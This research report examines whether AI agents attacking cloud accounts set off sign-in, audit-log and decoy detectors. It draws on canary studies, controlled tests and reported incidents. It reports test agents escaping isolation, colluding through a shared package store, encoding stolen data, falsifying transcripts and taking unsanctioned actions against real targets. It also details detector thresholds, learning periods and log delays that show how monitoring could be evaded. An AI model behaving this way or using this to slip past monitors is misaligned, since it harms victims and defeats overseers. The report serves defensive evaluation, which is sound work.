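Research on risk-based authentication, in which a service scores each sign-in for risk and asks for further proof of identity or refuses access if the score is too high, offers better measurements. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) studied 31.3 million sign-in attempts by 3.3 million users of a service owned by the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. It used a model that Freeman and colleagues published in 2016. For each feature of a sign-in, such as the IP address or browser, the model divides the value's share of all users' sign-ins by its share of this user's sign-ins. It then multiplies these ratios to get the risk score.

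If a network carries 2% of all sign-ins, the model multiplies the risk score by 0.05 for a user who makes 40% of their sign-ins from it, and by 4 for a user who makes 0.5% of their sign-ins from it. Another factor raises the score of people who rarely sign in.

At some settings, this model would have blocked over 99% of attacks in which the intruder had the right password and imitated some of the victim's circumstances, while rarely asking honest users for more proof. This is strong evidence that sign-in history can separate intruders from owners much better than travel speed alone. But the evidence applies only to new sign-ins, and an intruder who takes over an existing session may not make one.

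Such results can depend heavily on the amount of sign-in history and the model's settings. The average Telenor user had only four values per feature in their history, and with so little data, several machine-learning models that the researchers tried rated almost any change as high risk. A simpler model checked only for exact matches in the user's history, and a tiny change in its threshold cut protection against attackers using VPNs from 96% to 53%. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), a study of 780 users over 1.8 years, had already found that small adjustments matter greatly. Two cyber ranges could therefore run the same product at slightly different settings and report quite different detection rates.

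Large consumer services have reacted unevenly to new locations. *Is This Really You?* (2020) gave test accounts a sign-in history and then changed only the internet address. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud asked for no additional factor. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports tests of Google's checks with realistic and unrealistic travel times. Google reacted to the unrealistic journeys only on accounts for which it had required a phone number, but it reacted to the realistic ones on most accounts. One of the realistic tests followed two days without a sign-in, so the pause may have mattered more than the travel speed. A company may configure its checks more strictly than a consumer service does, but these results are a reason not to assume that a detector will react to every impossible journey.

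### Signals other than distance

A new device or network is often more informative than a new city. Entra's detection of unfamiliar sign-in properties compares the address, network, location, device and browser with the user's past at sign-in. Details appear in the reports within five to ten minutes, early enough for a useful lead time. The detection also covers token refreshes, unlike Defender's impossible-travel alert. Okta runs similar checks. By default, Okta treats a device as new if it does not appear in the last 20 successful sign-ins, and an IP address as new if it does not appear in the last 50.

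Repeated failed sign-ins are a weak sign of an agent that already holds a working credential. Defender compares the number of failures in a session with the baseline, and Microsoft also classes this as a behaviour, not an alert. Entra's password-spray detection, for attacks that try common passwords on many accounts, fires only once the attacker has found a correct password. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues added data on past attacks, including each user's failed attempts, to their model and concluded that services should use such data with caution or not at all.

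Two of Entra's detections concern multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In one, Entra compares the location of the device that requests the sign-in with that of the phone that approves it. If a phone in London approves a request from a computer in Sydney, Entra can immediately rate the sign-in as high risk. The other requires a user to deny an unexpected prompt and report it. In a cyber range without people or simulated users who do this, that alert cannot fire, however careless the agent is.

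Entra's anomalous-token detection is the closest match to a session takeover. Anyone who has a session's token can continue that session without a password or a prompt. The detection flags tokens that have an unusual lifetime or are used from an unfamiliar place. Microsoft warns that it produces more false alarms than normal at low and medium risk levels.

### What an agent would leave in the sign-in log

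An agent's language model may run in a data centre in one country while the agent's tools send requests from a machine in another. The identity provider logs only that machine's address. Whether a sign-in alert can fire depends mainly on what the agent has stolen.

| What the agent holds | Record at the identity provider | Impossible travel | Other signals that could fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AWS access key | None | Can't fire | None at the identity provider |
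| An application's secret | A service principal sign-in | Not among Entra's detections for programs | New network, country or client software; enumeration of the directory |
| An employee's password | An interactive sign-in | Can fire if the employee was recently active far away | Unfamiliar properties; suspicious MFA approval |
| An employee's session token, on another machine | Token refreshes, or nothing until the token expires | Possible, from activity in an application that Defender monitors | Anomalous token; unfamiliar properties |
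| Control of the employee's own computer | Sign-ins from the usual address | Can't fire without a second location | Enumeration of the directory |

The access key is the clearest case, because AWS checks it without involving the identity provider. An agent could use the key from ten countries in an hour without producing an entry in the sign-in log. Any evidence would be in CloudTrail, where the API-call detectors described in the previous section might find it.

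An agent with a stolen password does create an interactive sign-in, but an impossible-travel alert compares the locations of at least two sign-ins. If the agent works from a single address throughout, the alert can fire only if there is a recent record of the real employee somewhere else. Many test ranges have no employees, real or simulated, so every sign-in to the stolen account comes from the agent's location and the distance between them is always zero.

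Program identities have their own signals. They can't complete MFA, and speed would mean little for them because they don't travel. For service principals, Microsoft learns a baseline over 2 to 60 days, then looks for a new country, network, client program, credential type or target resource, or a change between a hosting provider's address and another kind. It also looks for enumeration of the directory (Entra's store of users, groups and applications), which is much closer to what an intruding agent does early in a run. All of these detections are offline, and none covers managed identities.

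Microsoft lists detections for the AI agents that companies register. They cover sign-in spikes, access to unfamiliar resources and failed attempts to reach forbidden ones, but not travel. These detections could help if an intruder hijacked a registered agent, but they would not apply to an AI attacker using a person's account.

### Making silence count

A missing alert is evidence of stealth only if the detector examined a sign-in and classified it as normal, because a detector also raises no alert when it has nothing to examine.

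Okta records the difference. Okta's *Behavior Detection System Log events* lists four outcomes for each check:

- POSITIVE: Okta found a change in behaviour.
- NEGATIVE: Okta had enough history and found no change.
- UNKNOWN: the user has too little history to judge.
- BAD_REQUEST: the sign-in lacked necessary information, such as a location.

If a tester creates every account on the morning of the run, the checks may return UNKNOWN all day. Only a NEGATIVE result shows that the agent's sign-in looked like the user's. An extra MFA prompt is poor evidence that the sign-in looked different, because a policy that uses these checks prompts the user after UNKNOWN and BAD_REQUEST as well as after POSITIVE.

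A manual test can easily fail to exercise the detector. In *Test Impossible Travel Alert*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, malvinportner (2022) described signing in from two countries through a commercial VPN to trigger Defender's alert, apparently without success. The thread offers two possible reasons. Somebody had edited the policy less than seven days before, so the detector might still have been learning, or it might have recognised the VPN and ignored the sign-ins. Nobody in the thread established which explanation was right, but in either case the lack of an alert would not have shown how well an intruder could hide.

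A valid test needs a user with a sign-in history. The atypical travel alert needs 14 days or ten sign-ins, whichever comes first. Defender's alerts need seven days, and the unfamiliar sign-in properties alert needs at least five days. Okta's longest default check looks at the last 50 successful sign-ins. Two weeks of ordinary work from one known city, at four sign-ins a day, would cover all of these, although program identities may need up to 60 days. The background users who make this history believable are part of the design of the whole range.

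The agent then has to take over one of this user's sessions while the user stays active at home. The agent's IP address should resolve to a distant country, and the tester should confirm this beforehand with the same kind of lookup that the detector uses. The tester also has to check that the relevant policy is on, that it sends alerts, and that the account's licence includes it, because Microsoft shows customers without its premium licence only a generic notice for many of these detections.

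A control is just as important. Before the run, the tester can prepare a second account in the same way and take over its session from the agent's machine. If that doesn't raise an alert, the absence of alerts during the run is no evidence about the agent. The control needs its own account, or the detector may learn to treat the agent's address as normal. After the run, the tester should wait 48 hours before recording that an offline detector raised no alert.

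If the tester gives an agent running in Sydney a token issued in London, an alert shows that the detector works, but the agent had no chance to avoid it. To test the agent, the tester could make two machines available, the employee's own computer and one abroad, and record which one the agent uses.

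## Have AI agents been detected in controlled cloud tests?

AI agents have set off alerts in controlled cloud tests, but few testers have published what their detectors flagged, and most of those who published sell detectors. AISI, which doesn't sell detectors, ran agents against a copy of its own research platform and reported what two alerting systems flagged.

### One agent, two alerting systems

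AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its teams spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a staging copy of the platform, deployed on AWS separately from the live one. The copy held no real data, but its detection systems and defences exactly mirrored those of the live platform. During the exercise, a model found a five-step path to other users' data for under £150.

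The teams assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and aimed to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI tried three methods. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running environment, and a security researcher directed a model, approving each action before it ran. The code review gave the alerting systems nothing to detect, because reading a code repository sends no requests to the account under attack.

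A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. AISI's more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment. This system scans the cloud environment remotely and also runs a small sensor on the hosts.

The result depended on the choice of detector. If AISI had only had the basic system, it could have truthfully reported that the same agent raised no security alerts.

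The exercise supports only limited conclusions because AISI gives no detection rate, number of runs or alert times, and it names neither product. Without alert times, nobody outside AISI can work out whether the advanced system flagged the agent in its first minutes or after it had reached another researcher's data. AISI also doesn't connect the alerts to the five-step path. The repeated attempts to assume credentials could all have failed before the agent found a route that worked, in which case the successful part of the intrusion may have raised no alert.

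It is also unclear how much audit logs contributed to the detections. CloudTrail records requests to assume a role, so a detector that reads CloudTrail could have caught the repeated attempts. The host sensor or network records more likely revealed the unexpected traffic. A staging environment also probably has less ordinary traffic than a live one, which would make unusual traffic easier to spot. AISI does not report how many false alarms occurred, so one can't tell whether the advanced system was better at recognizing attacks or just raised alerts more readily.

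### Ten models among decoys

Tracebit, which sells decoy resources called canaries, has published much larger numbers. On 1 June 2026, it released a study of ten leading models attacking a live AWS environment that contained its canaries. When it launched the study, the company said attacking AI agents were an existential threat to a company like itself, because a model can examine far more data than a person can when judging whether a resource is a decoy. Tracebit needed to know whether its product still worked, but it also had a commercial interest in reporting that it did.

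*Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports that across 951 runs, agents took an average of 14 minutes to reach administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in compromise, canaries warned the defender first, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. Two other Tracebit posts, *New Features* (Smith, 2026) and *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), add details and word some of the results differently.

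| Figure | What it measures | Runs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 951 | Attack runs | All ten models |
| 599 | Scored runs | Ten models under four conditions |
| 14 minutes | Average time to administrator rights (Brucato) or to a critical action (Cox) | "Top models" only, in Cox's version |
| 95.9% | Share in which the agent touched a canary before its first critical action | Runs that reached administrator rights; number not given |
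| Under 2 minutes | Median time to the first contact with a canary | Not given |
| 8 minutes | Median time from the canary's warning to the first critical action | Not given |
| 20% and 3% | Share of full compromises, without and with a warning about deception | Not given |

Smith says the 95.9% covers only agents that reached administrator rights, not all 951 runs, and none of the posts gives the number of those agents. The smallest group that could produce this figure is 49 runs, with 47 touching a canary in time. With 49 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 86% to 99%, while with several hundred it would be only a few points wide.

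The restriction to administrator rights leaves out some intrusions a defender would care about. An agent that copied protected data without becoming an administrator would not count in the 95.9%, whether or not it touched a canary. The posts also don't explain why Tracebit scored only 599 of the 951 runs. In a later study, Tracebit dropped runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a model being unavailable, and it may have done the same here.

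The posts also don't list the four conditions. Tracebit shows replays of agents attacking the same account with and without canaries, so the conditions probably varied whether there were canaries and whether there was a warning. If so, about half the scored runs had no canaries to trigger.

### How much warning is eight minutes?

CloudTrail takes about five minutes on average to deliver a record, which can greatly reduce the warning time a canary provides. Suppose an agent opens a decoy secret two minutes into a run and takes its first critical action at ten minutes. If the record takes five minutes to arrive, the defender gets the alert at seven minutes and has three minutes before the action instead of eight.

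The posts don't state whether the median of eight minutes is measured from when the agent touches the canary or from when the defender receives the alert. The same uncertainty affects the 95.9%, because an agent that touched a canary one minute before its critical action would have tripped it in time, but the alert would probably arrive too late.

Even on the more generous reading, Cox concedes that eight minutes is an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack. A company that revokes credentials automatically might manage it, but the company in the invented build server example would not, because its alert waited in a queue until nine in the morning.

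Tracebit's October follow-up, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), suggests that the time can be shorter still. It gave agents built on seven models a low-privilege AWS identity and two hours to work. Its nine objectives covered access to protected data, running code and gaining more privileges. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of the 71 control runs, which had only standard canaries, and averaged 2.48 objectives per run. In 41 of these runs (58%), the agent reached its first objective within five minutes.

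Five minutes is also CloudTrail's average delivery time. In more than half of the control runs, a detector that relied on delivered CloudTrail records would therefore typically have raised an alert no earlier than the first objective, even if it flagged the agent's first request. A detector that reads events more directly, as GuardDuty does, could alert sooner. These runs don't prove that agents had become faster since June, because some of the October objectives are easier than becoming an administrator and Tracebit tested a different set of models. The near-perfect success rate also excludes refusals, blocks by model providers and technical failures.

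Tracebit reports no canary alert rate for the control runs. One of its graphics labels these runs "No alert" even though they had canaries, but the label looks like marketing shorthand, not a measurement. The October study therefore neither confirms nor weakens the 95.9% figure. It does show that canaries that only raise alerts won't stop an agent when no one responds to the alerts.

### What a canary can't tell you about other detectors

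The share of runs that touch a canary depends partly on how many canaries the tester has planted. Suppose an account holds 20 secrets, one of them a decoy, and an agent opens five at random. The chance that it opens the decoy is 5/20, or 25%. If four of the 20 are decoys, the chance is

1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 72%

A high rate of alerts from canaries (decoys) may mean that agents are thorough, that the tester planted many canaries, or both. An agent that opens all 20 secrets in a test environment is certain to touch a canary, even if only one of the secrets is a decoy. Tracebit's posts on the June study don't give the number of canaries in the test environment.

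A canary alert is also weak evidence about how ordinary log detectors would perform. An agent can trigger a canary alert by opening a decoy secret with one well-formed request, without coming near any log detector's threshold. It can also send hundreds of requests to list resources and exceed several thresholds without ever opening a decoy. Tracebit's posts give results only for canaries, so they don't show whether GuardDuty, or a simple limit on denied requests, would have flagged the same agents earlier, later or never.

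Canaries should produce few false alarms, but legitimate AI agents can also trigger them. Smith describes coding agents that run on engineers' laptops with real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach, including canaries. Tracebit's customers have asked how to tell whether a developer's agent or an attacker's agent set off an alert, and the company now sells a feature that labels alerts accordingly. The 95.9% figure measures only how often canaries catch attackers, and the posts give no false-alarm rate.

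Tracebit also used AI models to help with the research itself, and its *AI Agents vs. Canaries* discusses how such models can skew results by agreeing too readily with the researcher. An outside group should therefore repeat the study before anyone treats its percentages as settled. Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* summarises the June results approvingly but does not replicate them.

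### Telling agents about decoys, and asking them to be quiet

When Tracebit mentioned to the agents that deception might be present, the share of runs ending in full compromise fell from 20% to 3%. In its later work, Tracebit uses "full compromise" to mean administrator rights plus a lasting foothold in the account.

The warned agents achieved less, perhaps because they avoided real resources for fear that they were decoys or because they gave up sooner, but this isn't evidence that the warning affected stealth. According to Datadog Security Labs, the canaries still worked as an early warning when Tracebit had warned the models. But few warned agents can have completed the attack. If Tracebit divided its 599 scored runs evenly among the four conditions, each had about 150, and the 3% that completed the attack would be four or five runs, so a detection rate calculated from them would be almost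 meaningless.

Cox points out that defenders can't use this effect directly because they don't write the attacker's prompt. But testers do write it, and one sentence in the prompt seems to have changed the success rate by a factor of nearly seven. Two teams testing the same model in the same range could publish very different results if only one team's prompt mentions decoys.

In a second study, *Context Bombs* (July 2026), Tracebit told agents to act as security testers, explore the environment fully, maximise their impact without destroying anything and be stealthy where possible. The study is mainly about stopping agents by planting text in a decoy secret that triggers the model's refusal to continue. The agents started with the access keys of a low-privileged identity in an AWS account with about 300 resources, named and configured to resemble a company's production environment. Misconfigurations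 in the account opened ten attack paths.

In Tracebit's tests, no run with canaries completed an attack path without raising a canary alert. Tracebit scored 152 runs in total, including control runs without canaries, and only 15% of the runs with canaries completed any path. If half of the 152 had canaries, this result is based on only about 11 successful runs.

Almost every agent probably opened the decoy, even in the runs that failed, despite the instruction to be stealthy. In the control runs, 91% of agents completed at least one path. An agent that never opened the decoy would have faced the same environment as the control runs and should have had about the same chance of success. If ten agents had skipped the decoy, about nine should have succeeded without an alert, but no agent did. Tracebit doesn't report when the agents opened the decoy, so some of the alerts could have come after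 the damage.

It is unclear how much this shows about deliberate stealth, because the prompt asked for full exploration and maximum impact as well as stealth "where possible". An agent that follows the instruction to explore everything will open secrets. The result does show that a mild request for stealth does not by itself keep agents away from decoys. An attacker who cared more about staying hidden might write a very different prompt.

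### Zealot on Google Cloud

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system of agents called Zealot and ran it in an isolated Google Cloud environment with intentional flaws. A supervisor agent directs three specialists, for networks, web applications and cloud services, and decides after each step which should act next. Its only instruction was to take sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

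Zealot scanned the network, found a vulnerable web application and used it to obtain a cloud access token. It used the token to list permissions and datasets, then chose a dataset labelled "production". When Google Cloud denied it access, the agent created a storage area, exported the data there and gave itself permission to read it.

Unit 42 did not report whether anything detected Zealot during the test. Its article ends with a list of eight alerts that the company's Cortex products offer for similar behaviour. Four concern enumeration, so they could fire early. Two concern data copied to an outside account, so they could fire only when the agent was achieving its objective. Unit 42 did not report whether or when any of the eight fired during the test, or how often legitimate work triggers them.

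If Google's default logging settings applied, the audit log would have recorded the new storage area and the permission change, but probably not much of the earlier listing. A detector using only that log might have had little evidence of the intrusion until the agent was close to the data.

Unit 42 also argues that detectors tuned to human attackers struggle with agents because agents act so fast. It presents no measurements for this, and speed can just as well help a detector. The agent in the invented burst of 300 requests exceeded a limit on denials because it sent the requests so quickly, whereas a person typing them over an afternoon might never have reached it. The better argument is that an analyst has less time to act on an alert if the agent needs only minutes to finish.

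Unit 42 does not name the models it used in the Zealot test or say how many runs it did, and people sometimes had to step in when an agent got stuck in a loop. The test demonstrates that agents can link several known weaknesses together, but it provides no evidence on how often such an intrusion raises an alert.

### Will agents stay noisy?

Some of the noise in these tests came from poor judgement. Unit 42 describes an agent that examined an internet address at length, although a person watching could see at once that it was irrelevant. Zealot also added its own login keys to a machine it had taken over, without being asked. Each unnecessary action gives a detector another chance to catch the intrusion. As models get better at judging what is relevant, they may well produce less of this noise even if nobody trains them to be stealthy.

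Other noise is harder to avoid, because an agent in an unfamiliar account has to do some enumeration unless it already has an inventory. Better judgement can reduce the number of requests, but there is reason to expect cloud intrusions to keep producing audit-log records that differ from the account's normal activity, though perhaps fewer.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect defenders to be substantially worse at detecting attacks by agents than conventional attacks. Conventional automated attacks repeat the same steps on every machine, so defenders can write one signature, a pattern that identifies the attack, and use it everywhere. An agent can choose different steps and write new code during each attack. The researchers also expect that agents may stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors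 and blend in with the legitimate AI tools companies now run.

These arguments don't all apply equally to the control plane. New code can defeat a detector that looks for known malicious files, but CloudTrail records the request, not the program that composed it. However often an agent rewrites its script, the log will still show a request for a list of users. Variation helps against an audit-log detector only if it changes what the agent requests, how often, in what order or from where.

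An agent can stay below a threshold, but doing so takes time. If the agent in the invented burst had kept to the monitoring script's usual 20 requests an hour, its 300 requests would have taken 15 hours instead of three minutes. An anomaly model could still have flagged the unfamiliar services. But waiting is easier for an agent's operator than for a human intruder, who has to sit through those 15 hours. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to carry out many intrusions at once, and an operator with a thousand targets may not mind if each one takes a day. The slower pace would give a defender more time to respond, if something had raised an alert.

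The argument about blending in seems the strongest of the three, and Tracebit's experience supports it. If engineers' own agents list resources, open secrets and occasionally touch canaries, an intruder is harder to tell from a colleague. A company that had no coding agents last year might have treated a burst of list requests as clearly suspicious. Once every engineer has an agent, the same burst may be routine, and an anomaly model that learns from the account's activity may gradually stop flagging it, even if the attacker's agent is no stealthier than before.

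In Tracebit's June tests, however, nearly all the agents that reached administrator rights touched a canary first, even though they were built on ten models and probably differed in how they worked. Agents can use very different methods and still look for the same valuable things, such as passwords and keys, so defenders can place decoys where agents are likely to look. This works only while the decoys are convincing, and Tracebit expects models to identify badly maintained ones quickly.

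Mittelsteadt and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they recommend decoy systems built to attract AI agents, among other measures. They also acknowledge that almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave. They forecast a detection gap, and the cloud tests so far are too few and too lenient toward noisy agents to refute it.

Noise also helps only a defender who responds well. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which did not study cloud accounts, compared two AI defenders in the same enterprise scenario. A small model called alias2-mini, designed to run on an organisation's own machines, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did and removed malicious software that the larger model left in place. But it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. Although alias2-mini was much the better defender by time to first detection, the attacker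 took over 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as when there was no defender.

According to the same study, however, attacking and defending agents can use the same models, so progress that makes attackers harder to detect may also make defenders better at reading logs. Whether the two effects cancel out will depend on what each side can see. No AI analyst, for example, can find a pattern in read requests that the account didn't log.

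To test whether agents will remain noisy, researchers could run the same model in the same account under two scoring rules, one that rewards only completing the objective and one that also deducts points for each alert. Ordinary users and their coding agents would need to be active in both runs. If the penalised agent raised far fewer alerts and still succeeded, the noise in today's tests would mostly reflect a lack of incentive to avoid detection. No published cloud test describes such a penalty. Even Tracebit's agents, which were told to be stealthy where possible, were not penalised when a canary fired.

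## What did logs reveal in real intrusions carried out with AI agents?

In the published cases, investigators could reconstruct much of what happened from the logs, mostly after the intrusion was over. In cases where the alerts are also public, detectors fired while the agents were still active, and much of the delay happened because people didn't connect the alerts or understand what they meant.

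The security company Sysdig reconstructed two intrusions by outside attackers, one in November 2025 and one in May 2026. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents that AISI was testing targeted real people and organisations on the internet. The remaining case involves a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

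| Case | Where the evidence was | Alert at the time? | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS account, November 2025 | CloudTrail | Not public | Not public, but the intruder lost access after 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Web-facing machine and AWS account, May 2026 | A recording of the intruder's commands, and AWS requests | Not public | Not public |
| Hugging Face, July 2026: Hugging Face's side | Security data from several systems | Yes, but nobody connected the signals in time | No more than about two and a half days after entry |
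| Hugging Face, July 2026: OpenAI's side | OpenAI's internal security monitoring | Yes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Nine days after agents first reached Hugging Face's production systems |
| AISI, July 2026 | Outgoing network traffic | Yes, on 28 July | Up to three days |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | The known dates don't show this | The known dates don't show this | At most 84 days |

### How much warning could CloudTrail have given?

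*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the timeline of the November intrusion from CloudTrail logs. The intruder started with an access key left in publicly readable storage and gained administrator rights eight minutes later. The average in Tracebit's tests was 14 minutes.

In the timeline, the first refused attempts to assume administrator roles came at minute 6. If a rule had flagged them and CloudTrail had taken its average five minutes to deliver the records, the alert would have arrived at about minute 11, three minutes after the intruder gained administrator rights. But it would still have come 47 minutes before the intruder used the account's AI models, at minute 58, and 91 minutes before the intruder started an expensive machine for AI computing, at minute 102. Whether the alert counts as early or late therefore depends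 on which objective the tester chooses.

Sysdig doesn't report whether any such alert fired. It lists eleven detection rules from its own product that suit this kind of activity, but the list is not a record of alerts in the victim's account. The intruder was cut off after 1 hour 51 minutes, and Sysdig doesn't say who or what did it, or what prompted it.

The report counts 19 compromised identities, but 14 of them are separate sessions under six roles. The other five are users, so there are 11 distinct roles and users. A detector that counts refusals per session would split a role's refusals across its sessions, while one that counts per role would add them together. The separate log of AI prompts wasn't switched on in the account, so the investigators could see that the intruder had used AI models 13 times but not what the intruder had asked them.

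For the May case, *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) uses a recording of the intruder's commands as well as the AWS requests. The intruder searched a compromised machine for credentials at 18:24, first used one on AWS at 19:26:31, and began reading an internal database at 19:31:53. With average delivery, CloudTrail's record of the first AWS request would have reached a detector 22 seconds before the first database query. The intruder made that request only to check whose credential it was, and few companies would raise an alert on such a check. A detector on the compromised machine could have given more than an hour's warning.

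Sysdig's account is inconsistent about timing. Clark puts the whole intrusion at under an hour, but the report's timeline spans about 69 minutes. Clark also describes a four-minute gap between the theft of the credentials and their first use, but the timeline shows 62 minutes. That difference would matter a great deal to a defender, who might revoke a key within an hour but probably not within four minutes.

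The May intruder sent twelve requests for a stored secret in 22 seconds, from eleven internet addresses. A rule that counts requests per address would have counted at most two from any address, while one that counts requests per access key would have counted all twelve. Both Sysdig intruders used AWS access keys, so a sign-in log would probably not have helped.

Clark reports no alert and doesn't say who owned the environment. A full recording of an intruder's commands is more typical of a decoy system than of an ordinary company server. If this was a decoy, any discovery time would be weak evidence of how quickly a company would have noticed the intrusion, since all activity on a decoy is suspicious.

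### How strong is the evidence of AI use?

CloudTrail has no field that identifies an AI agent, so Sysdig had to infer AI use from what the intruders did and wrote.

The evidence that an AI agent carried out the November intrusion is circumstantial. Brucato and Clark point to the speed of the attack, the thorough error handling in the intruder's code, a link to a nonexistent code repository, and attempts to reach AWS accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012. The intruder also named one session "claude-session". But AWS's documentation uses 123456789012 as an example account number, so a person adapting sample code could have left it in. The session name might refer to the Claude models that the intruder later used in the account. The nonexistent repository is harder to explain without a language model, but it suggests only that a model wrote some of the code, not that an agent carried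 out the intrusion.

The May evidence is better because much of it concerns decisions made during the intrusion. The intruder guessed the names of database tables without any sign of which application the database served, and used values from one command's output in the next command. A note in Chinese among the commands, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", reads like a model's planning. The commands were also formatted so a program could easily split up and read the results.

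Clark concedes that a well-made script could show any one of the formatting signs, and bases the case for an agent on their combination. Clark argues that no person could have worked from six internet addresses at sub-second speed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Clark also puts the pace at about one block of commands every ten seconds, and software can vary the address even when a person is typing. An agent still seems the most likely explanation.

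For the incidents at Hugging Face and AISI there is no such doubt, because the organisations running the agents identified them as their own.

### Alerts that did not stop the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with detecting the intrusion. The system uses a language model to sort the company's security data for signs of real trouble, and it flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals.

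According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later timeline by the consultancy noze, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but the company did not give them high enough priority or connect them while it was happening. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the signals late. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that the agent spent about two and a half days inside the network before Hugging Face cut it off on 13 July.

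Much of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that slow escalation was part of the problem.

The logs were more useful after the attack than during it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and had AI models analyse them, which took hours instead of the days people would have needed. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The agent had encoded some of its traffic. As noze reports, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the rest became readable once the investigators had reproduced the encoding. The logs contained the evidence throughout the attack, but an alert rule that searched for those secrets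 as plain text would have missed most of them.

OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three alerts:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a sweep for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through a shared store of software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
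- On 5 July, an alert followed an outage of that store. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual API calls related to identities, associated with roles for the package store.

Agents regained internet access on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, two weeks after the first alert. That interval overstates how much warning OpenAI had, since the 27 June alert concerned an earlier run and nobody could have known that Hugging Face would become a target. But by 5 July responders had seen agents misuse the same store twice, and they repaired it without recognising how the agents were cooperating. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages at that point,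 although responders had come across them on 27 June.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The 19 July alert is the nearest equivalent in any of these cases to the API-call detectors described earlier, but it detected agents' activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, unaware of its own agents' role. On 20 July the companies identified the agents by combining their evidence, which had not been enough separately. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents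 had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store.

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they couldn't confirm how the company noticed. They found that agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, for instance by making one command look like another.

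OpenAI, by contrast, says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two reports may use different definitions, because a log can accurately record a command that conceals what actually ran. Either way, the falsified passages are a reason to check transcripts against server-side records such as CloudTrail's.

### One hour at AISI, and up to 84 days in Australia

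AISI responded much faster once it had an alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026, including trying to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through the Tor network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

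The slowest step was the alert, which took up to three days to arrive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agent's use of Tor triggered the alert, and it would also trigger GuardDuty's fixed rule for Tor in a cloud account. An agent that did equal harm over an ordinary connection might not have set off that alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. The maintainer of the software project had caught the malicious code by reading it, without help from AISI's monitoring.

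The longest interval between access and report was for the Medicare portal. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Discovery took at most that long, but whoever made the report may have known about the access for weeks. In that case, much of the delay was in disclosure, and better alerts would not have shortened that part.

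### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

The table includes only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 intrusions in a year, and defenders notice 50 and publish five. Readers will see five detected intrusions. They would see the same if defenders had noticed 950 and published five, so readers can't tell from the published cases whether defenders noticed 5% of intrusions or 95%.

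Discovery times are biased in a similar way. If half of all intrusions were discovered within three days and half after a year, a list compiled six months after they happened would contain only the quick discoveries, and three days would look typical. A list of known cases compiled in August 2026 would probably have omitted the Medicare portal case, which has the longest interval here.

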